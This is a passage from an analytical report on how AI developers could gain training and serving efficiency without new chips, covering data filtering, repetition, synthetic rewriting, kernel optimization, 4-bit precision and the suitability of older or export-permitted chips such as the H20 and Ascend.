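Filtering helps most when compute is scarce. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the sample and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained on the text many times. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text could start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP. The developer with a million chips, which produces 1.3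 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, would need 77 years to reach that. The estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, but it suggests that filtering would remain useful on fixed hardware.

Removing duplicates saves compute because a second copy of a page teaches the model less than a new page. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) cites an image dataset where finding near-duplicates took only about 1 percent as long as training. According to the same paper, some reported savings leave out the compute used for selection. One method, LESS, picks examples that change the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target task would, and its developers reported the GPU-hours for this separately from the gain. Anyone working with a fixed number of chips has to subtract those GPU-hours from the compute saved in training.

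A training mixture is the shares of code, books, web pages and other sources in the data. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing the mixture raises the best performance a model can reach only if the original mixture differs from what the developer wants the model to do. Otherwise it can only make learning faster, and the advantage fades with more training. In a test where the training data already matched the target, equal shares gave a perplexity of 19.71 (lower is better), and five optimized mixtures gave between 19.66 and 20.17. Faster learning is still useful when chips are scarce, but the optimized mixtures sped it up very little in this test.

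Developers can also save their best data for the end of pretraining, a stage often called mid-training. Changes to the parameters get smaller towards the end, so later text does not overwrite what the model learns at this stage. A small collection of good text also has to be repeated less often than if it were spread over the whole run. Mid-training can take a substantial share of the compute. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports using about 10,000 of 38,600 GPU-hours on it for a small reasoning model. It is hard to tell how much compute the ordering itself saves, because developers usually change the data at the same time.

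### Repeating scarce text

Strict filters leave less text to train on. DCLM's filtered collection has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a training run with as many tokens as LLaMA 3-70B's would go through it about four times.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text in models of up to 361 million parameters. On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after a number of passes given by

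critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

where D counts all training tokens, including repeats. LLaMA 3-70B trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, which gives roughly ten passes. If the formula holds for a model 200 times larger than any it was fitted to, four passes would lose little.

Too many passes over the same data make a model worse. An influential 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues predicted that the benefit would level off, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) both found that loss eventually rises. Lovelace and colleagues recommend putting extra compute into a larger model instead. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 2.2-billion-parameter model that made three passes reached a perplexity of 17.73 (lower is better), compared with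 20.44 for a 700-million-parameter model that made ten. But the larger model needs three times as much computation per token when it serves users. Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, is a remedy that takes less compute. It cut the penalty for repetition by about 70 percent.

The limits differ in post-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a smaller set of long reasoning examples can work better than adding new ones.

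A chip freeze would ease the shortage of training text. Developers run short because training runs are growing faster than the supply of human writing. On fixed hardware, the largest feasible run would stay about the same size.

### Rewriting text

A developer can have a model rewrite web pages instead of discarding them. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on rewritten text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web collection. That 7.7-fold saving fell to 2.7-fold against Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's collection of synthetic text. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in these results, but *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, reports a similar benefit.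 At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone.

These savings are measured against a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, and DatologyAI rewrote pages it had already selected for quality, so filtering alone would have produced part of the 7.7 figure. The 2.7 figure is a better guide to what a developer with good data could still gain.

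Rewriting seems to work mainly by packing more information into each token and by adding kinds of text that are scarce on the web. Only 2.7 percent of web text is conversational, for example, although chat is one of the main uses of language models. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of web pages did as well as textbooks and stories that a larger model wrote from scratch, which suggests that the larger model's knowledge was not essential.

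The size of the gain depends on the test. A model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on pages rewritten as tables scored about 19 points higher on a reading test than one trained on DCLM, but lower on a test of everyday situations. Results also vary widely for SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026), by SYNTH's developers, reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points, even after the other two had received extra training in answering questions. But in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. SYNTH's developers acknowledge that their models do badly on tests of broad web knowledge.

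### What synthetic text costs

Generating synthetic data turns inference compute into training data. *DataOrchestra* (2026) estimates the compute required by applying the usual 2 × N FLOP per token, where N is the model's parameter count, to both input and output tokens. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens. If the model read about as many tokens as it wrote, this took 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run took about 14,700 H100-hours, which implies a utilization of about 6 percent.

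Training a 70-billion-parameter model once on those tokens would take 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 142,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. Writing the text therefore adds about 10 percent to the chip time, which is worthwhile if a rewritten token is as useful for training as at least 1.1 ordinary ones.

The result is very different when a large model writes the training data. REWIRE, an earlier project, used a 70-billion-parameter model and about 352,000 H100-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. At that rate, writing 486 billion tokens would take three times as much GPU time as training on them. Each token would have to be as useful as four ordinary ones to justify the compute, unless several models were trained on the same data.

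Small models seem to be good enough for rewriting training data. Niklaus and colleagues trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model on rewritten data. It scored 14.4 when a 270-million-parameter model did the rewriting, 16.9 with a 1-billion one, and 17.1 with a 12-billion one. DatologyAI saw little gain from rewriting models beyond 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues saw none beyond about 8 billion. This probably doesn't extend to writing solutions to hard problems, because the model has to be able to solve them.

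### When synthetic text makes models worse

If each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, rare facts and unusual phrasings gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. The evidence for it in ordinary pretraining is mixed. Kang and colleagues found no signs of it with rewritten web text, but did find some in mixtures containing textbooks written from scratch. They tested only one generation, so their results don't show what happens after several.

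Mixing human text into synthetic training data helps. The model scored 12.3 when trained only on pages rewritten as tutorials, and 14.3 when half the training text was ordinary web text. The best share of synthetic text may be lower for large models. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, training on two-thirds synthetic text became slightly worse than training on one-third as models grew. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* found that gains from synthetic mathematics text faded at around 300 billion tokens.

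Rewritten training data can also be too repetitive. Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen 3 and SmolLM2 models of the same size rewrite pages as mathematics problems. Qwen 3 always produced both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 completed the solution only 68 percent of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better, apparently because the text was more varied. In a larger sample, 76 percent of Qwen 3's outputs started with the same word.

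Checking synthetic data for correctness can prevent model collapse, but enforcing a tidy format can do harm. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simple statistical model, that retraining on filtered synthetic data can improve the model instead of degrading it. The outcome depends on the amount of data, how strict the checker is, and whether its errors lean in one direction. The model picks up any consistent bias in the checker, and generating more text does not remove it.

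### Expert solutions and task environments

Some useful data does not exist on the web, so developers pay people to create it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) describes PhDs and doctors writing questions, answers and reasoning, and programmers building copies of websites like Airbnb and Amazon for models to practice on. He estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each have around $1 billion in yearly revenue. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including training environments.

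An expert's solution saves the compute a model would use to find it by trial and error, and the saving grows with the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a model succeeds once in 8,000 attempts, activates 100 billion parameters per token and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Finding one solution then takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on average, or about 44 H100-hours at 10 percent utilization.

A developer can buy a given expert's knowledge only once. The data remains useful for later models, but further progress requires new data, usually on harder problems that fewer people can solve. Beren thinks spending on such data could plausibly grow three- to fourfold a year. At threefold growth, $2 billion would become $54 billion after three years. He doubts that developers could cover all human skills this way, and thinks the need for so much expert data suggests that current models lack some essential ability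 to learn.

The objection is strongest for written answers. An environment with a reliable automatic check stays useful longer, because the model can keep practicing in it until it solves nearly every task. AI agents can also build some new tasks, as Cursor's do, so the supply does not depend entirely on people.

### How much algorithmic progress is really data progress

Beren argues that better data accounts for much of the progress that compute does not explain, which forecasters often attribute to better algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the much older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He bases this argument on experience and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

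*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a test of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are equivalent to yearly factors of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for model design. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, far less than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

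This is good evidence for small models on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. It is weaker evidence about leading models, whose training runs are millions of times larger. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that filtering matters less at that scale. Many improvements in model design, meanwhile, make large runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't show. The test also left out synthetic and expert data, so it could have missed part of the gain from data too.

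A rougher estimate comes from nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for about 1/600 of what the original cost in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8 in that saving, cheaper hardware for 6, learning algorithms for 5 and faster software for 2.5. Epoch AI also thinks better data is probably the main source of software progress, but notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

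Based on these sources, data probably contributed more than model design to efficiency gains in small pretraining runs, and plausibly did so at the frontier too. But much of the gain from data came from selecting better parts of the same web archive. If Wang and colleagues are right, such gains shrink as the training data comes to match the tasks developers care about.

### Data work without new chips

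Experts could still write solutions and programmers could still build environments during a chip freeze. Developers might fund more of both with money they could no longer spend on new chips.

At FinePhrase's speed, a million H100s could rewrite 5 trillion tokens of web text, equal to a third of LLaMA 3-70B's training data, in about nine minutes. Generating solutions to hard problems with a large model takes much longer. In the earlier example of a model that learns from its own long reasoning, a million solutions would take about five days.

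The compute used to test data is harder to reduce. For MobileLLM-R1, choosing the data took about 6,800 GPU-hours, or 15 percent of the total. A single H100 can run a test of 10¹⁹ FLOP in about seven hours, so a large developer could run millions of them. But the best data for a small run may not be the best for a large one, as Mohri and colleagues found with data filters. To be confident about a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer might want tests of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a hundred of those would use as much compute as the training run.

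*Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the observation that AI systems could automate much of this testing. They could propose far more mixtures than people do and choose more carefully which to try, but each large test would still occupy the same chips for just as long.

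## Faster software and lower numerical precision on existing chips

Better data reduces the FLOP that a model needs to reach a given score, while faster software increases the FLOP that the same chips deliver. Software has room to improve because utilization is often below half in training and usually much lower when the chips generate text.

### The roofline rule

To finish a calculation, a chip has to move numbers between its main memory and its arithmetic units, and it has to do the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

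time ≥ the larger of (FLOP / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model, after the shape of its graph. An H100 can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. It therefore needs to do about 295 FLOP for every byte it reads to keep all its arithmetic units busy. Below that threshold, faster arithmetic would not help. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed but faster memory, so its threshold is only about 206, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026).

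The rule gives only a minimum time because it leaves out communication between chips, the time it takes to start each program, and hardware failures. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s at 41 percent utilization. Utilization was 38 percent in the stage that trained the model on very long texts, which needs more communication. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54 percent for the same model on up to 2,304 H100s. The higher figure is probably due in part to newer software.

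### Prefill and decode

A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each pass through the model reads the parameters from memory once. In prefill, that one read serves every token of the prompt, often thousands, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, it serves a single token. A 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2 FLOP per token, so decode does about 1 FLOP per byte read, on a chip that needs 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

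A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. For each token, an H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the model from memory and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most about 210 tokens per second for one user, with its arithmetic units busy 0.3 percent of the time.

Batching helps because the chip can read the parameters once for many users' requests. With about 300 requests in a batch, reading the parameters would no longer delay the arithmetic. But each request also has its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each earlier token. The cache lets the software avoid reprocessing all the earlier text for every new token. Attention still has to read the whole cache each time, so a larger batch means more caches to read.

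For LLaMA 3-70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 6.6 gigabytes for a request with 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the parameters and 76 such requests. With that many requests, each decoding step reads nearly all of the memory, which takes 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic (not counting attention) takes about 1.3 milliseconds. Utilization is therefore about 5 percent, at the low end of what Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) similarly finds that, for the models it analyzes, the FLOP per byte level off at between 1/22 and 1/5 of what is needed to use the chips fully, however large the batch, unless requests share a cache.

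### Keeping the chips busy

A kernel is a program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. Ordinary kernels read their input from main memory and write the result back, even if the next kernel needs it immediately. A fused kernel does several operations before writing anything to main memory.

The best-known example is FlashAttention. Standard attention stores a table of scores for every pair of tokens, or 64 million entries for 8,000 tokens, then reads it back for further processing. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. It produces the same result while moving far less data to and from memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) reports training GPT-2 up to 3 times faster than with the widely used Hugging Face software, and up to 1.7 times faster than with Nvidia's more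 carefully tuned Megatron-LM.

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of the computation it performs. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) made the attention kernel 1.7 to 3 times faster than the first version, but it made whole training runs at most 1.3 times faster.

Better use of memory allows larger batches. Serving software used to reserve enough cache for the longest answer a request might need. With paging, it allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, so more requests fit on the same chips. The software can also keep a cache for reuse, which helps with agents because they send the same instructions and history to the model at every step. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the company's agent software adds new text only at the end. Changing earlier text would make the cache useless for everything after the change.

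Speculative decoding puts idle arithmetic units to work. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes hardly longer than generating one token because the chips read the parameters only once. The large model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, using a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged, and adds one token of its own. If it accepts each of n proposed tokens with probability a,

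expected tokens per pass = (1 − aⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With four proposals and an 80 percent chance of acceptance, this is about 3.4 tokens. The gain shrinks when large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy, because checking tokens that the model then rejects takes time from other requests.

Developers can also run prefill and decode on separate chips, so a long prompt doesn't delay other users' answers and engineers can choose the best batch size for each phase. In training, software can send one layer's results to other chips while the chips compute the next layer, which avoids much of the wait for communication.

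In reinforcement learning, a batch of rollouts takes as long as its longest one. If rollouts average 9,000 tokens and the longest has 32,000, places in the batch are in use only 28 percent of the time on average. The software can fill the empty places with new rollouts and keep generating while other chips update the model. Some rollouts then come from slightly outdated parameters, but this hardly affected the performance ceiling in the ScaleRL tests.

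Nvidia measured the combined effect of such changes on its GB300 chips, using the industry benchmark MLPerf. The two sets of results are six months apart and use the same kind of chip:

| Model and test | Tokens per second per chip, before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with limits on response time | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, no limits | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with limits on response time | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
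| Llama 3.1 405B, no limits | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

The gains were smallest for the older, simpler model without response limits, where engineers had probably already made most of the possible improvements. The chips were also new at the first measurement, so part of the gain came from adapting software to them.

### From 16 bits to 4

Numbers with fewer bits take less time to move and, on chips with built-in support, less time to multiply. Nvidia's GB200 doubles its peak speed with each step from 16 to 8 to 4 bits.

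The drawback is quantization error, the difference between a number and the nearest value the format can represent. The usual 4-bit format has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To fit the data into this range, the software divides each small block of numbers by a shared scaling factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.9, the scaling factor is 0.9/6 = 0.15, so 0.40 becomes 2.67 and rounds to 3, which gives 0.45 when multiplied by the scaling factor. If the block also contained an outlier of 12, the scaling factor would be 2, and 0.40 would become 0.2 and round to zero.

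Nvidia's format, NVFP4, limits this damage by using more precise scaling factors and blocks of 16 numbers, half as many as the competing MXFP4. Each block has an 8-bit scaling factor, so a number takes 4.5 bits on average. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) combines NVFP4 with several other techniques. One is stochastic rounding, which would round 2.67 up to 3 67 percent of the time and down to 2 otherwise, so that errors average out instead of building up in one direction. Another mixes numbers together before rounding so that no single outlier dominates its block.

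A developer's chips determine which number formats it can use at full speed. The A100, from 2020, has fast arithmetic for 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell (which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300), added 4-bit ones. An older chip can still store parameters in 4 bits and convert them to 16 bits after reading them. In the earlier example, this would shrink the 8-billion-parameter model from 16 to 4.5 gigabytes, and an H100 could generate tokens for a single user up to 3.6 times faster. Training and prefill would gain little, because arithmetic limits their speed.

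### What lower precision costs

Training in 8 bits is already common. In benchmarks by Patel and Nishball, H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 reached 54 percent of peak speed in 16 bits and 39.5 percent in 8 bits. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so training in 8 bits was about 1.46 times faster rather than twice as fast.

The longest 4-bit training run in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* used a 12-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58 percent on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62 for an 8-bit version, but its coding average was lower, at 56.7 compared with 59.5. Its loss was less than 1 percent higher than the 8-bit version's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. About 16 percent of the main layers stayed in 16 bits, as did attention.

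*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several 4-bit training methods. After a trillion tokens, the loss was less than 1.2 percent above that of 16-bit training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81 percent above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Training broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer of the smaller model used 4 bits. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the final loss of an 8-billion-parameter model was between 0.87 and 6.53 percent above the 16-bit result, depending on the 4-bit training method.

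Loss falls slowly with compute, so even a 1 percent gap matters. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling training compute lowers loss by 3.5 percent. Then a gap of 1 percent is equivalent to about 22 percent more compute, and a gap of 1.5 percent to about 35 percent. Training in 4 bits would have to be at least 1.35 times faster than in 8 bits to make up for the 1.5 percent gap. Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones, but if the whole run speeds up only as much as it did between 16 and 8 bits on the H100, the net gain is under 10 percent. The real trade-off may be better, since most benchmark scores hardly changed and switching to higher precision near the end of training reduces the gap.

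Finding out which method works best also takes a lot of compute. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first.

Serving a model in low precision is easier than training one that way, because rounding errors can no longer make training break down. In tests of its own inference chip, OpenAI ran two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, in 4 bits. But rounding can still change a model's answers. The good scores of the 12-billion-parameter model don't rule this out, because Nvidia trained it in 4 bits but tested it in 16.

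### Kernels written by AI

Writing a fast kernel takes experts weeks or months, but a program can check and time the result automatically, so the task suits AI agents well. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early success, in which an AI system of that name made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23 percent faster and so reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. Those figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5 percent of training time. AlphaEvolve also made one FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 percent faster, and its method for scheduling data center jobs recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

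The 2026 results for individual kernels look much larger. In *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), more than a thousand agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. On 209 problems taken from real AI models, the kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference code, which uses the standard PyTorch library. On single operations they were 4 times as fast, compared with about 10 times for a perfect kernel.

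But such a speedup is less impressive if the code it replaces was poorly tuned. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written kernels with the best libraries written by human experts. The average gain was only 1.6 percent across 22 combinations of operation, input size and chip. For one operation from a newer model design, which experts had presumably tuned less, two rounds of AI work about doubled the speed. Large developers already use tuned kernels for their most common operations, and Qu and colleagues expect their own kernels to bring much smaller gains in a real serving system.

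OpenAI has published the best evidence on a whole workload. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the kernels that serve the company's models. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut total serving costs by 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model for speculative decoding, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same chips can generate about 1.44 times as many tokens. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) adds that people led the process. A month later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as expert code on the company's new chip, but only for selected parts of a model.

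Even small savings matter at scale: if a million chips were training models, a 1 percent saving would free the equivalent of 10,000 of them. The search for savings also needs chips, because every candidate has to run on real hardware. In the work by Qu and colleagues, the first 2 percent of candidates brought 81 percent of the improvement, and the rate of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did.

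The kernels are also hard to check. A faulty kernel usually returns plausible wrong numbers instead of crashing. The agents' kernels had a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to review at the rate the agents wrote them. One fast kernel passed all the official tests but failed on extreme inputs, so the team replaced it with a version less than a third as fast.

### Does software only keep pace with new chips?

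*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that most of this engineering only keeps chip utilization from falling, because each new chip is harder to use fully than the last.

The second version of FlashAttention reached 73 percent of peak speed on the A100. The third, written for the H100, was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the second and reached up to 740 trillion FLOP per second, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). That is about 75 percent of the H100's peak, which implies that the second version had reached only 37 to 50 percent on that chip. The rewrite therefore brought utilization back to about its level on the A100. Blackwell then needed a fourth version. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) notes that the best kernels still take expert teams months for each generation of chips.

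The same history suggests that if chips stopped changing, software would improve performance for a while, because no new generation would make the old kernels inefficient again. In Patel and Nishball's benchmark, software alone raised utilization on unchanged H100s in 2024 from 34 to 54 percent at 16-bit precision and from 29.5 to 39.5 percent at 8-bit. But when they tracked a smaller model from November 2024 to April 2025, its training speed improved only slightly. Most of the software gain on a given chip may therefore come within about its first two years.

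Newer chips would have more room for software improvements. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that training throughput on the GB300 rose by about half between November 2025 and June 2026. Yet new hardware has usually contributed more than later software. By Nvidia's figures, the GB300 generated 4.7 times as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens per second as the H200 when the GB300 first appeared in the benchmark, and better software then increased its speed by a factor of 1.68.

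### How much room is left

Raising utilization from 40 to 80 percent would double a developer's output once, but 80 percent is optimistic for training. FlashAttention-3 reaches about 75 percent of peak on a single operation after years of expert work, and a full training run also includes communication and less efficient operations. Reaching 55 or 60 percent seems more realistic and would multiply output by 1.4 to 1.5. Training in 4 bits could add a further gain on Blackwell chips, much more than on older ones.

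Serving has more room to improve because it runs so far below the chips' peak speed. Storing parameters and caches in 4 bits instead of 8 would nearly halve the data that decode has to read, and OpenAI's factor of 1.44 suggests that even a well-tuned system still had savings left in 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that a setup can still gain a factor of about 3 after engineers have made the easy improvements. But precision can be halved only twice more between 4 bits and 1, and the chips discussed here have no faster arithmetic for formats below 4 bits.

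A reasonable guess is that better software and lower precision could increase the output of today's chips by a factor of 2 to 4, with training near the lower end and serving near the upper. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, the gain would equal between about seven months and just over a year of algorithmic progress.

This ceiling applies to running a given model on a given chip, but developers can also redesign the model to suit the chip. In LLaMA 3-70B, groups of eight attention heads share one set of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. If chips stopped changing, developers would have more reason to fit their models closely to the hardware, and each new model design would give kernel writers, human or AI, new work.

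## Which AI work can run on older or export-permitted chips

If no new chips arrived, developers could get more from the several generations they already own by giving each chip the work it does best. Chinese companies have years of practice at this because US export rules have kept the best chips from them since 2022.

### What each chip offers

By the roofline rule, arithmetic speed usually limits pretraining and prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode. Memory size determines how many long requests fit on a chip. The links between chips matter most when one model is spread across many chips that must exchange results at every step.

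| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links | 16-bit FLOP per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | no 8-bit floating point | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 156 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | 295 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 37 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 206 |
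| Ascend 910C | about 780 | no 8-bit floating point | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s | about 244 |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | – |

Nvidia lists twice these speeds for the H200, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The H20 figures are from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The A100 figures are from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, which copies Nvidia's data sheets. The H800 is an H100 with slower links.

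Huawei makes the Ascend chips. The 910C's speed is calculated from a keynote by Huawei's Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, which gives 300 quadrillion FLOP per second for a system of 384 chips. Huawei had planned 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the 950PR, but TrendForce reports the lower figures above for the card Huawei sells. A second version, the 950DT, should have 4 TB/s and was due in the last quarter of 2026.

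These specifications suggest the following rough ratings:

| Work | Main needs | A100 | H800 | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining | Arithmetic, links | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Usable |
| Fine-tuning | Arithmetic, memory size | Usable | Strong | Usable | Strong | Usable |
| Generating rollouts | Bandwidth, memory size | Usable | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
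| Serving long reasoning | Bandwidth, memory size | Usable | Usable | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Rewriting text for training | Arithmetic and bandwidth | Usable | Strong | Usable | Strong | Usable |
| Small experiments | Arithmetic, mature software | Usable | Strong | Weak | Strong | Usable |

A chip rated "weak" for a task can still do it, but slowly. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's solutions took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the earlier estimate. At 40 percent utilization, 64 A100s could do that in two days and 64 H20s in a little over four. A data test of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes an H100 about seven hours, would take an A100 22 hours and an H20 almost two days. That delay would slow a researcher who needs the result before choosing the next test, but one running hundreds of tests in parallel might not mind.

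### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the US limits on arithmetic speed, which allowed it to keep the memory fast. The slow arithmetic makes the chip poorly suited to pretraining. At 40 percent utilization, ten thousand H100s could do the computation for LLaMA 3-70B in about 18 days, while ten thousand H20s would need 123. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because high utilization is easier to reach with slower arithmetic units.

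The H20 can beat the H100 at decode. In the earlier example, eight H100s held LLaMA 3-70B and 76 requests with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each. Eight H20s can hold the model and 95 such requests. Both sets of chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their memory once, and the arithmetic takes less time than that even on the H20s. With more requests, the H20s therefore generate about 25 percent more tokens per second. Published comparisons give similar figures. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the advantage of one of Nvidia's chips for China at over 20 percent, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives 20 percent for the H20 at peak.

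*Ban the H20* uses this to argue that a limit on arithmetic speed misses what matters for reasoning models. The argument is strong for a developer that owns several kinds of chip. An H20 can replace only 0.15 of an H100 in pretraining, but about 1.25 H100s in decode. Reasoning models need more decode, both to serve users and to generate rollouts, so the H20 becomes more valuable as developers shift compute to decode.

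The advantage depends on the model, however. DeepSeek's models compress the KV cache and share it across 128 attention heads, so the chip does about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads. An H20 can do only 37 in the time it takes to read a byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit again. A model design that suits the H800 can therefore underuse the H20's memory bandwidth, which is its main strength.

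Prefill is a problem on the H20 with any model. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group serves DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, using one eight-chip server for each prefill unit and groups of 16 chips for decode. Huawei's 950PR has the opposite balance, with arithmetic that is fast relative to its memory. Epoch AI attributes this to China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which led Huawei to build the 950PR for prefill and save the scarce memory for the 950DT.

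### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, is the best-known case of a strong model trained on restricted chips. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, adapting the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

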